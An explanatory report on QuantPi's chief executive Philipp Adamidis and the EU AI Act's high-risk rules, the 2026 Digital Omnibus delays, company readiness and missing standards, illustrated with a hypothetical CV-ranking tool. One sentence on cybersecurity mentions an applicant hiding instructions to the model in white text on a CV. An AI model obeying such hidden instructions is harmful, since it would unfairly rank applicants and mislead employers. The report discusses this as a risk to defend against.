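# Philipp Adamidis on EU AI Act readiness and the testing of high-risk AI

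## Philipp Adamidis, QuantPi and the EU's rules for high-risk AI

Philipp Adamidis is the co-founder and chief executive of QuantPi, a German company that sells software for testing and governing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Such testing is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has been in force since 1 August 2024. It requires companies to test AI systems classed as high-risk, record the results and show that the systems meet a list of requirements before putting them on the market. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, chiefly to give companies more time. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

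Adamidis has a master's degree in business from Saarland University and has worked in the technology industry since 2017, according to his author profile on the technology news site Built In (*Philipp Adamidis*). The profile also lists an earlier start-up, Laneflare, which he co-founded. dfv Euro Finance's conference biography (*Philipp Adamidis*) adds that he started his first business at 16. QuantPi began in 2020 as a spin-off from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a research centre in Saarbrücken.

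In October 2022 QuantPi raised €2.5 million in a pre-seed round, a very early stage of outside investment, led by the Berlin venture capital firm Capnamic. The company planned to hire, bring its platform to market and develop uses in finance, autonomous driving and health, according to Müller (2022), in *Successful funding round for QuantPi*. In February 2024 the European Innovation Council, an EU funding body, granted it another €2.5 million for a platform to manage the risks of generative AI. Only 7% of 648 complete applications succeeded, according to Müller (2024), in *EU investment boosts QuantPi's mission for trustworthy AI technology*.

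CISPA published both articles and had supported the company from the beginning, so they are better evidence for sums and dates than for the quality of the technology. Adamidis's remarks in them are general. In 2022 he described the company's vision as "enabling society to live safely and empowered with intelligent machines", and in 2024 he spoke of safe and responsible AI "without slowing down progress". CISPA, not Adamidis, claims in the 2024 article that QuantPi's platform verifies that AI systems can pass tests for compliance with EU standards. The AI Act was not yet law when the article appeared. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online's chronology.

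### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work (except for medical or safety reasons). Companies may sell and use high-risk systems only if they meet the Act's requirements. Some other systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, come with a duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content. Most AI systems fall into none of these groups and face no new obligations, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the law. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models that many other products run on.

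The system's intended purpose determines its risk tier. Using a language model to rank job applicants is high-risk, while using the same model to help staff book desks is not.

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One depends on Annex I, which lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system is high-risk under this rule if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an assessment by an independent body. AI-based medical software is a typical case. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this rule. Under the current text in the Official Journal of the European Union, a component that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where sector law supplies most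 of the rules.

The other route runs through Annex III, which lists uses in eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and insurance, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system on this list can still escape the class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four grounds for the exemption:

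- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment;
- it only prepares the ground for an assessment.

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database.

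The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI, with comments open until 23 July 2026, and its *Employment* page applies them to hiring software. A program that checks whether an applicant belongs to the bar association performs a narrow procedural task and is not high-risk. The same is true of one that schedules interviews. A tool that compares CVs with a job description, scores the applicants and gives recruiters a "top 5" list is high-risk. In the Commission's example, recruiters may review and override the ranking, but it remains a primary input to their decision. *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, warns employers that adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification.

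### Provider and deployer

The Act places most of its duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. Article 3 defines both terms, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the definitions with the recent changes marked. If a software company sells the ranking tool to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built the tool for its own recruiters would be both.

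The bank's duties are lighter. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool's performance, assign a competent person to oversee it, and make sure that any data the bank feeds in are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and a rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

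An employer can also become a provider without writing any software. Under Article 25, it does so if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use, for instance by setting up a general chatbot to rank CVs. The original supplier must then cooperate, which under the Digital Omnibus includes providing sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The employer then has a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

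### What the provider must do

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system, and Article 17 adds one for the company behind it.

The first requirement is risk management, which the European Commission's *Article 9* page describes as a continuous process that runs for as long as the system exists. The maker of the ranking tool must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, most obviously discrimination in hiring. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter who reads only the top five applications, and reduce the risks by design where technically feasible. It must pay attention to people under 18, which matters if employers use the tool to pick apprentices. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", and the provider is the first to judge whether it is.

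Article 9 also contains the Act's central rule on testing. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to its purpose. A metric is a quantity to measure, and a probabilistic threshold is a level that the system must reach with some stated likelihood. For example, the maker of the ranking tool might decide in advance that, among equally qualified applicants, women must reach the top five at no less than 90% of the rate for men, and that the test must establish this with 95% confidence. The article doesn't specify any metrics or thresholds, so the provider chooses them. They must suit the tool's purpose, but a weak test could still meet the rule's formal requirements.

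Article 10 concerns data. Many ranking tools learn from past hiring decisions, and if a company mostly hired men for technical jobs, a model trained on its records may learn to prefer men. The provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for such biases, especially where a system's outputs shape its later inputs, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Ranking tools face this feedback risk because the people they recommend become the hires their next versions learn from. The data must also fit the place and setting of use, so CVs from one country may be a poor basis for ranking applicants in another.

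Summaries sometimes make this duty sound stricter than it is. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the law firm CMS, refers to data sets that are "relevant, representative, free of errors, and complete". The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires data to be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete.

To check whether the tool is biased against an ethnic minority or people with disabilities, the provider needs to know which applicants belong to those groups, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. An exception in the Act, now in Article 4a, allows the provider to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice. The provider must restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else and delete them once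 it has corrected the bias. The Digital Omnibus extended the exception to deployers, so the bank may run its own check but is not obliged to.

Article 11 requires the provider to record all this in technical documentation before the system reaches the market, and Annex IV lists the contents. The ranking tool's file must cover its purpose and design, the origin of its data, the testing procedures, and the metrics for accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects. It must also include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up.

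Article 12 also requires the tool to log events automatically over its lifetime so that the provider and the employer can trace problems and monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, so the provider of a ranking tool has to work out what its logs need. A sensible log would include at least the time of each ranking, the model version and the resulting scores, because without them nobody could later reconstruct why an applicant was ranked in a particular position.

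Article 13 requires transparency towards the deployer. The provider must supply instructions that let the bank's recruiters interpret a score and use it properly. The instructions must state how accurate the tool is and on what metric, which circumstances could make it less reliable and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. If the provider tested the tool only on applications for office jobs, an employer hiring warehouse staff needs to know that.

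Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Recruiters must be able to understand the tool's limits, notice automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), disregard or reverse a ranking, and stop the system. An override button would be weak compliance if the screen showed a ranking without reasons, because recruiters would have no grounds for pressing it.

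Article 15 requires the tool to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain them throughout its life. Accuracy is hard to define here because there is no list of correct rankings to compare against. The provider could measure agreement with experienced recruiters or the later performance of the people hired, but the two measures may produce different results. Robustness means, for example, that a CV should not drop twenty places because the applicant saved it in another format. Cybersecurity includes resistance to manipulation, such as by an applicant who hides instructions to the model in white text on a white page.

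Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures that cover, among other things, design, testing, data handling, incident reporting and who is responsible for what. The system must be proportionate to the company's size, but the Act does not let a small provider lower the level of protection.

### Conformity assessment and fines

Before the tool goes on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show whether the tool meets the requirements. The Act sets out two forms of this assessment.

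In the first, internal control, the provider assesses itself. DATUREX's *Annex VI* reprints the official wording, which requires three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that the way it designed, developed and monitors the system matches the documentation.

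In the second form, a notified body, an independent organisation officially designated for this work, assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. Under Annex VII, it can demand further evidence, and it must run adequate tests of its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that the second form rarely applies to Annex III. Providers follow internal control for points 2 to 8 of the list, which cover everything except biometrics. For biometric systems, they may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that carry a presumption of conformity) or, where available, common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body. AI in Annex I products goes through the procedure that the product law already prescribes, with the AI requirements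 added.

Employment is point 4 of Annex III, so the maker of the ranking tool assesses its own product, and no outsider has to see the test results before the first employer uses it. National market surveillance authorities can demand the file later. Until they do, applicants' protection depends on how well the provider chose and ran its tests. The Commission can require notified bodies to assess other Annex III uses, taking into account how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies exist. A provider that substantially modifies its system must repeat the assessment.

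Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) gives a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including breaches of high-risk duties. For large companies the maximum is the higher of the two figures, so a provider with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million for selling a ranking tool that breaks the high-risk rules. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000 for the same breach. The Digital Omnibus extended this lower limit to somewhat larger companies. Article 99 also sets a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider that embellished its test results in answer to an official request would risk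 this fine.

### The deadlines before and after the Digital Omnibus

The Act was designed to apply in stages. The high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus postponed both dates because the standards and national authorities the rules depend on were late. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council gave its approval on 29 June. The final text appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, at "the very last minute" according to the law firm Garrigues' notice *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

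| Rules | Date as first adopted | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

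The maker of the ranking tool has gained 16 months, which left about a year to prepare as of early December 2026. It may have longer, because under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that starts selling its ranking tool to private employers in November 2027 could keep selling the unchanged version indefinitely without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches a month later would need one.

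## Adamidis's argument for shared AI governance inside companies

Adamidis's earliest known public remarks on the risks of AI appeared in January 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. *CISPA start-up QuantPi explains how machines think* (Theobald, 2022) quoted him as saying that companies often don't know what an AI system has learned or how it arrives at its predictions. He called this a possible "legal and economic risk" but named no law. QuantPi's product at the time, AutoXAI, was supposed to show which data and criteria had gone into a model's decision.

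At the time of QuantPi's October 2022 funding round, Adamidis told EU-Startups that AI could benefit humanity, but that "certain people and technologies are needed to enable this positive coexistence". The technology he had in mind was QuantPi's own platform. Gerhardt (2022), in *QuantPi raises 2.5 million euros*, also reported that he pointed to harm AI had already done, such as chatbots writing racist tweets and autopilots causing accidents. Neither example fits the Act's high-risk class well, since general chatbots usually fall outside it and the Act leaves cars mostly to the EU's vehicle safety laws.

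EU-Startups, not Adamidis, added that the planned law would fine companies "who cannot explain the decisions taken by their AI systems". The adopted Act has no such general rule, only narrower transparency and explanation duties for high-risk systems. A ranking tool may comply even if it uses a neural network that nobody can fully trace, and authorities can fine a provider that explains its tool very well but never tested its accuracy.

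When QuantPi won its European grant in February 2024, Adamidis spoke of safe AI "without slowing down progress", as Müller reported, but gave no reason to think that safety and speed go together. A month later, commenting on a partnership with the auditing firm BABL AI, he spoke of the "compliance status of AI systems" (Werner 2024, *BABL AI and QuantPi Announce Partnership*).

Adamidis does not mention the AI Act, its deadlines or its high-risk duties in any of his known statements, in English or German. His colleagues have been more willing to discuss the subject. BABL AI billed Lukas Bieringer, QuantPi's head of policy, as a speaker at an April 2024 webinar on complying with the Act. Another colleague, Mahesh Chandra Mukkamala, gave BABL AI a podcast interview, *Ensuring AI Testing, Risk Assessment, and Compliance*.

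### The 2025 article

In *Why You Need Collaborative AI Governance to Accelerate Adoption*, published by Built In on 26 March 2025, Adamidis (2025) makes his case for combining safety with speed. He argues that companies would adopt AI faster if their departments governed it together. AI governance here means the roles, rules and records by which an organisation decides which AI to use and answers for it.

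Adamidis begins with a study from the consulting firm BCG, which found that only 26% of companies have the capabilities to move beyond proofs of concept (small trials of an idea) and get tangible value from AI. He attributes a "significant portion" of the difficulty to people and processes.

Adamidis faults companies for letting their departments work separately. Technical teams care about how well a model performs, compliance teams about the rules, and business leaders about the return on investment. He wants each group to keep its own aims but understand the others' early, because otherwise the groups get in each other's way, projects slow down and people lose trust in the system.

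Adamidis argues that testing is needed because trust takes more than good results under controlled conditions. A company also has to know how the system behaves in varied situations, how it handles edge cases (rare or extreme inputs) and whether it is biased. But a technical test report is of little use to most of the people who need to act on it. Compliance officers need audit documents and explanations of the model's behaviour. Business leaders need to know the effect on revenue and customers, and senior management needs an overview of every live or planned system and its risks.

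Companies have usually handled this with long meetings and reports written by hand. Adamidis recommends software that applies the same testing framework to every AI project and turns the results into a different report for each group: a model card (a summary sheet about a model) for the engineers, a dashboard for business leaders and a compliance report for the lawyers.

Suppose a test of the hiring tool finds that women reach the top five at 84% of the rate for men. The engineer has to find out which inputs cause the gap. The compliance officer has to know whether 84% is below the company's threshold, and the sales manager has to know how long a repair would delay the launch. If all three work from the same test, they can debate what to do instead of whose figures are right.

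Adamidis also says companies can set up AI quality councils, where people from different departments discuss strategy, risks and conflicts. He says they "may consider" appointing a chief AI officer to oversee AI strategy, promote responsible practices and get the most from the investment, and that they should train employees to understand and work with AI, covering data quality, bias detection and ethics.

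### The evidence that shared governance speeds adoption

The article's two main figures give the argument only limited support. Besides the BCG number, Adamidis cites a report by the research firm Everest Group, which found that about 90% of generative AI projects never reached production. Everest Group counted projects, while BCG counted companies, so a company that tries ten ideas and launches one good one has a 90% failure rate but could still belong to BCG's successful quarter.

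Some failures are also desirable. If a compliance officer stops a ranking tool because it disadvantages women, the project counts toward the 90%, even though governance worked. Neither figure measures legal compliance, and a company can make money from a tool that breaks the law. Both figures are more than 20 months old as of December 2026, so they are a poor guide to how companies are doing now.

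Adamidis gives no number for the share of problems that come from people and processes. Even a large share would not show that separate departments are to blame, since the category could also include managers who picked the wrong task or employees who didn't want the tool. Discussing the law in CORDIS's *AI risk tests expose hidden flaws in generative AI*, Bieringer instead names missing technical evidence as the main obstacle.

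The claim about departments is plausible, and others in the trade make it too. Resaro, which also tests AI, argues in *Quality is key* that business, governance and technical teams need a "shared language" because they disagree on what makes an AI system good. In CORDIS's *Innovating responsibly in an AI-driven era*, Bieringer praises QuantPi's platform for engaging everyone involved in a system's life. But both companies sell testing, so they benefit if customers believe they need what it provides. QuantPi's sponsor entry on a page of the computer company HPE advertises an approach to testing that "fosters cross-functional collaboration", which is close to what the article recommends.

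Adamidis doesn't mention QuantPi in the article's text, and he concedes that "Tools alone are not enough". But he also argues that quality councils work much better when their members arrive with information from modern governance tools, and he even expects this to make their discussions "unbiased". Shared data can settle what a test measured, but people who want a product to launch will still tend to read a borderline result generously.

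There is also a case for keeping departments at a distance. Because the maker of a ranking tool assesses itself, its compliance team may be the last people able to object before an employer starts using the tool, and objecting is harder if their performance is judged by the launch date. Adamidis allows for this distance by keeping the departments' priorities distinct. He makes the council a place for resolving conflicts but doesn't say who makes the final decision there.

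Separate reports for separate readers could hide important results from some of them. A dashboard for business leaders might show that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters 92% of the time but leave out the 84% figure for women. The departments would then be no closer to a shared understanding of the tool. Including every failed test in every version of the report would be a sensible precaution.

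The article's main weakness is that Adamidis cites no study showing that councils or shared tools speed up adoption, and describes no customer's experience. Such a study would have to compare similar companies with and without them, or follow the same companies before and after introducing them. A simple correlation wouldn't be enough, since companies that already succeed with AI have more systems to govern and therefore more reason to set up a council.

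### Where the proposals help with the AI Act

The proposals are rather more convincing as advice on the Act, although Adamidis didn't present them that way. The Act doesn't require a quality council, for example, but it does require a provider to set its metrics and thresholds before testing, and no single department is well placed to choose them.

If each job attracts 50 equally qualified applicants, half of them women, the provider would need the rankings for about 180 jobs to show with 95% confidence that the hiring tool meets the earlier threshold of 90% of the men's rate. That figure comes from a standard statistical approximation and holds even if women and men did equally well in the test, because with fewer jobs a biased tool could produce an even result by luck. If the provider lowered the threshold to 80%, about 40 jobs would be enough, so halving the gap that the company tolerates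 makes the test more than four times as large.

An engineer can work out those numbers but can't say whether an 80% threshold is defensible under discrimination law. A lawyer can judge that, and someone who knows recruitment can say whether 180 comparable sets of applications exist. If the three meet only after the test, they may find that the sample was too small to prove anything or that the threshold was too lax to defend.

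Standardised reports would help with the technical documentation, because software can collect much of the required material as the tests run. But it can't reconstruct why the designers chose one data set over another if nobody recorded the reason.

The law doesn't require a chief AI officer. Such an officer could ensure that the company allocates responsibilities and names competent overseers, as the Act requires, but in a bank with dozens of AI systems the officer couldn't also oversee the daily ranking of applicants. Another weakness of Adamidis's version of the job is that the same person promotes responsible practices and maximises the return on AI. EU data protection law doesn't allow a company's data protection officer, who holds a comparable post, to have other tasks that create a conflict of interest.

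Training was the only proposal that was already a legal duty when the Built In article appeared. Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, had applied since 2 February 2025, seven weeks earlier. It covers providers and deployers of AI systems, including systems that are not high-risk. In its original form, it required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

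The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) softened this duty in July 2026. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, taking into account what these people already know, where they will use the system and on whom. Companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The lawmakers explained that the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of company and was especially hard on smaller ones.

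The Council had wanted a voluntary measure, while Parliament preferred a more prescriptive duty. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman calls the compromise a binding "obligation of means", meaning that a company must make an effort but doesn't have to achieve a set result. In *EU AI Act* (2026), KI-Campus welcomed the duty's survival, though as a German platform for AI courses it has an interest in training. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

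The postponement of the high-risk rules doesn't affect Article 4, so a bank that uses a ranking tool today must already take steps to improve its recruiters' understanding of it. A short course on what the scores mean and why people trust them too readily would be a reasonable start. The programme Adamidis describes, which covers data quality, bias detection and ethics, is more than most of those recruiters need, but it would suit the employee the bank must put in charge of overseeing the tool. From December 2027 that person will have to be competent, and attending a course won't be enough to prove it.

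## How ready companies are and what they lack

A company can be ready for the AI Act in three senses. It may know the rules and which of its own systems are high-risk. It may have the people, procedures and records that the Act calls for. And it may have technical evidence, meaning test results that would convince an outsider with no reason to trust the company.

Suppose the maker of the ranking tool has correctly classified it as high-risk, trained its staff, set up a risk committee and written a template for the technical documentation. An engineer tests the tool against the 90% threshold for women, but uses ten jobs when the test needs about 180. The engineer finds that both sexes do equally well and signs the report. With 95% confidence, an even result from ten jobs shows only that women's rate is at least about 64% of men's. An inspector could therefore reject the conclusion, even though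 the company knows the rules, followed its procedure and has complete paperwork.

In the 2026 CORDIS article, QuantPi's Lukas Bieringer says that most companies cannot produce "technical evidence of conformity that holds up" before a notified body or auditor. He considers the problem worst for generative AI, because traditional benchmark reports are insufficient and harmonised standards are missing. He explains that generative systems typically fail by being unstable, giving materially different answers to the same kind of prompt when the phrasing, language or context changes. A benchmark that includes only one version of each question would miss this instability.

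Bieringer, not Adamidis, makes this claim, and he gives no figures for it in the article. In his 2025 article, Adamidis blames departments that work separately. QuantPi sells what Bieringer says is missing.

### What the studies found

The closest independent support comes from a small study, *AI Act High-Risk Requirements Readiness*, a 2025 research poster by Wagner, Gupta and colleagues. It is based on nine interviews of about 55 minutes each, six with people at one company that makes network video systems for security and surveillance and three with independent experts. The company had well-established practices for human oversight, record-keeping and technical documentation, and its cybersecurity was mature. Data quality, accuracy, robustness and performance testing geared to customers were still open challenges. So the company was good at keeping records but less sure of the measurements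 that should go into them, much as Bieringer describes.

The poster covers only one company and doesn't single out generative AI, where Bieringer sees the biggest gap. Wagner and colleagues also found that the legal department was doing most of the work on the Act at the time, so "knowing the rules" may have meant that the lawyers knew them but the engineers didn't.

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a broader study, gives a more mixed picture. It draws on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society. Many of the companies were building processes. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the human resources company Empion, said her firm had analysed its risks, thoroughly validated its systems and built testing into their architecture. She expected to be prepared when the rules took effect.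 If she is right, Empion is an exception to Bieringer's claim, but the researchers did not inspect the companies' test results.

Other companies didn't know what to prepare for. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, said it was unclear how anyone would audit the firm, since no body had yet been designated for the AI Act. Tiplu had to guess which work to do now and which to put off. This complaint differs slightly from Bieringer's, because a company in Tiplu's position may be able to run tests but can't tell which ones its auditor will want.

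The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, came closer to his view. It told the researchers that small companies that meant to comply with the bias rules might still be unable to prove compliance, because they didn't know how far data protection law let them use sensitive data for fairness tests.

Companies in regulated industries start from a better position. The bank N26 estimated the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and existing German banking rules at about 90%. But its examples were risk management and quality management, so the figure is better evidence of the bank's processes than of its ability to show that a particular credit model is fair.

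Some companies still did not know which risk category they fell into. Sejal Tolksdorf, who works on regulatory questions, put their question as "Are we prohibited, high risk or are we low risk?" An industrial engineering company complained that the EU had not delivered the examples it promised. The Commission then missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. It released a draft in May.

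Hacker and colleagues chose interviewees to cover a range of sectors and company sizes. This helps to discover problems, but it can't show how many companies have them. The study also has some commercial ties. The German AI Association supported it, and *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) lists Kilian as a board member of that association and chief executive of CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems.

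*Wer nicht wagt, der nicht gewinnt?* (2026), a much larger study of risk classification by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, covers 628 German AI start-ups. A language model assigned each start-up a risk class based on its riskiest use of AI, and people checked the results. They couldn't classify 69 start-ups (11%) because public information was incomplete or the class depended on how a customer would use the system. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk.

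In 2021 the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. That figure isn't quite comparable with the German study's, which counts a start-up as high-risk even if only one of its products is. Still, a quarter of start-ups is a lot, and the institute found the high-risk ones concentrated in fields such as health and transport and in functions such as human resources.

The study measures which companies will have to comply, but not whether they can. Among 111 generative AI start-ups, only 12% had high-risk duties, while 59% had the lighter transparency duties. Bieringer emphasizes generative AI, and evidence for these systems may be the hardest to produce, but relatively few of these start-ups will need it for the high-risk rules.

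For a third German study, *Zwischen regulatorischem Anspruch und praktischer Umsetzbarkeit*, carried out for the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, Folschweiller (2026) held workshops with seven founders from three start-ups between 16 October and 2 December 2025. All three teams knew the Act. Two believed its duties didn't currently affect them, because they had judged their own systems not to be high-risk, and two found some of its terms unclear.

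Folschweiller acknowledges that seven founders can't represent an industry, but their answers do show how little "knowing the rules" can mean. Founders may have read about the risk classes and still put their product in the wrong one, and then they will never start collecting the evidence that Bieringer says is missing. His diagnosis fits companies that have settled their risk class and set up their procedures, but for many smaller firms classification is the more urgent problem. Interviews can't show how many companies hold adequate evidence, because somebody would have to read the test reports.

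### Who will examine the evidence

The notified bodies Bieringer mentions are much more relevant to some companies than to others. A medical device maker like Tiplu already deals with one. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems, so the maker of the ranking tool may never deal with one. The first outsider to read its test results could be a customer, an authority or a court.

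Customers are already asking suppliers about the Act. A small legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that its clients wanted to know whether it had the Act in view and what it could already do. Tiplu had seen tenders that required a product to meet, now and in future, all legal requirements "that may apply". Soeder added that buyers still had little expertise. A supplier could promise to meet all such requirements without having run a single test. A bank buying the ranking tool would learn more by asking for the number of jobs tested, the threshold and when the provider set it.

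Under the Digital Omnibus, the technical documentation must "demonstrate" that the system complies and give authorities clear and comprehensive information to assess this, so a file that only describes the company's procedures would not be enough.

If a rejected applicant sued for discrimination, the court might want to know how the tool treated her, which a good average across 180 jobs wouldn't show. The provider would need the logs from her application as well as the test report.

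### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are meant to specify what counts as adequate evidence. A provider that follows one cited in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If such a standard described how to test a ranking tool for bias, and the provider had followed it, an authority would have to show that the tool broke the law despite this. Without such a standard, the provider has to defend its own choice of metric, threshold and sample size.

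In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards. The request covers ten areas:

- risk management
- data quality and governance
- logging
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

The organisations missed the target date of August 2025.

The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, arrived almost a year later. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it. Bieringer's remark that harmonised standards are "missing to date" is therefore no longer literally true.

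It remains largely true of the evidence he was talking about. EN 18286 supports Article 17 on quality management, so it helps companies with their processes. It can require the maker of the ranking tool to have a testing procedure, but separate standards on data, accuracy and robustness cover the measurements themselves. In July CEN-CENELEC presented EN 18286 as one of the first parts of a wider set of standards.

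Companies also can't simply rely on ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard, which describes how to set up a management system for AI. The European Commission ordered a new standard because it considers the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 too different from those of the Act.

The drafting has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). This matters to people outside the industry because whoever writes the standard on bias will influence how much unequal treatment a hiring tool may show and still pass.

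### The dispute over postponement

The late standards were the main argument for postponing the high-risk rules. Toffaletti (2025), who heads the DIGITAL SME Alliance, made the case for small firms in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*. He wrote in October 2025 that companies were supposed to show compliance with standards "that don't exist yet", and counted 15 of 45 planned standards that had been published. Those 15 must include general AI standards, since the first one written for the Act came out the following July.

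Other support was late too. Only eight of the 27 member states had clearly named their market supervision authorities, and only Spain had a regulatory sandbox ready, a controlled setting where companies can try out systems under supervision. Toffaletti feared that small firms would guess at the requirements and then have to redo the work, while large companies with compliance departments could absorb the cost. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, which also recommended a postponement, cites a 2021 estimate prepared for the Commission that put the first-year cost of compliance at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product at a company with 50 employees.

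The argument is weaker than it sounds in one respect, because harmonised standards are voluntary and the duties are in the Act itself. A provider could have tested its ranking tool for bias in 2025 with ordinary statistics. But it had no assurance that an authority would accept the method, which is why the European Commission calls the standards "decisive for legal certainty". The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) likewise explains that late standards and late preparations in the member states had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

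Critics of the delay included the consultancy ADC, which warned in June 2026 that firms were already building AI into their operations and would pay more to change suppliers and designs later, as reported in CFOtech UK's *ADC warns EU AI Act delay could raise compliance costs* (2026). It advised companies to start with measures likely to help under any final standard, such as logging, clear responsibilities and models that can be tested. A consultancy has an obvious interest in clients starting early, but the advice is sound. A company that keeps its test data and model versions can recalculate a result when the standard arrives instead of starting again.

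Elianne Anemaat, a senior manager at ADC, also said that every month of delay matters to the people these systems are used on, because a badly designed system can decide whether someone gets a job interview or timely care. The exemption for systems already on the market strengthens this objection, because the rules may never apply to an older, unchanged tool that ranks job applicants.

Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, told Hacker and colleagues that many of the delays were closely linked to the companies themselves. He found it somewhat "hypocritical" to cause a delay and then cite it as a reason to reopen the law. Zerhusen of Empion said that companies that took the Act seriously were spending heavily on it, while others ignored it because there was nobody to enforce it. A later deadline prolongs the disadvantage for the companies that take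 it seriously.

Toffaletti wanted the duties for small firms to start at least six months after all the standards, sandboxes and guidance were in place. The Commission's original proposal also tied the start to the availability of standards or other support. The adopted law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards on accuracy and bias are late again.

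Bieringer takes no position on the postponement in the CORDIS article, although lawmakers cited the gap he describes there as a reason for it. The postponement could help or hurt QuantPi's business. A later deadline makes testing less urgent for its customers, but while the standards are missing, companies have more need for someone to tell them what a good test is.

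## What QuantPi's tests can and cannot show about compliance

QuantPi sells a platform that turns requirements into measurements of an AI system and compiles those measurements into reports. Most public descriptions of the platform come from the company or its partners, so they are better evidence of how it is designed than of how well it works.

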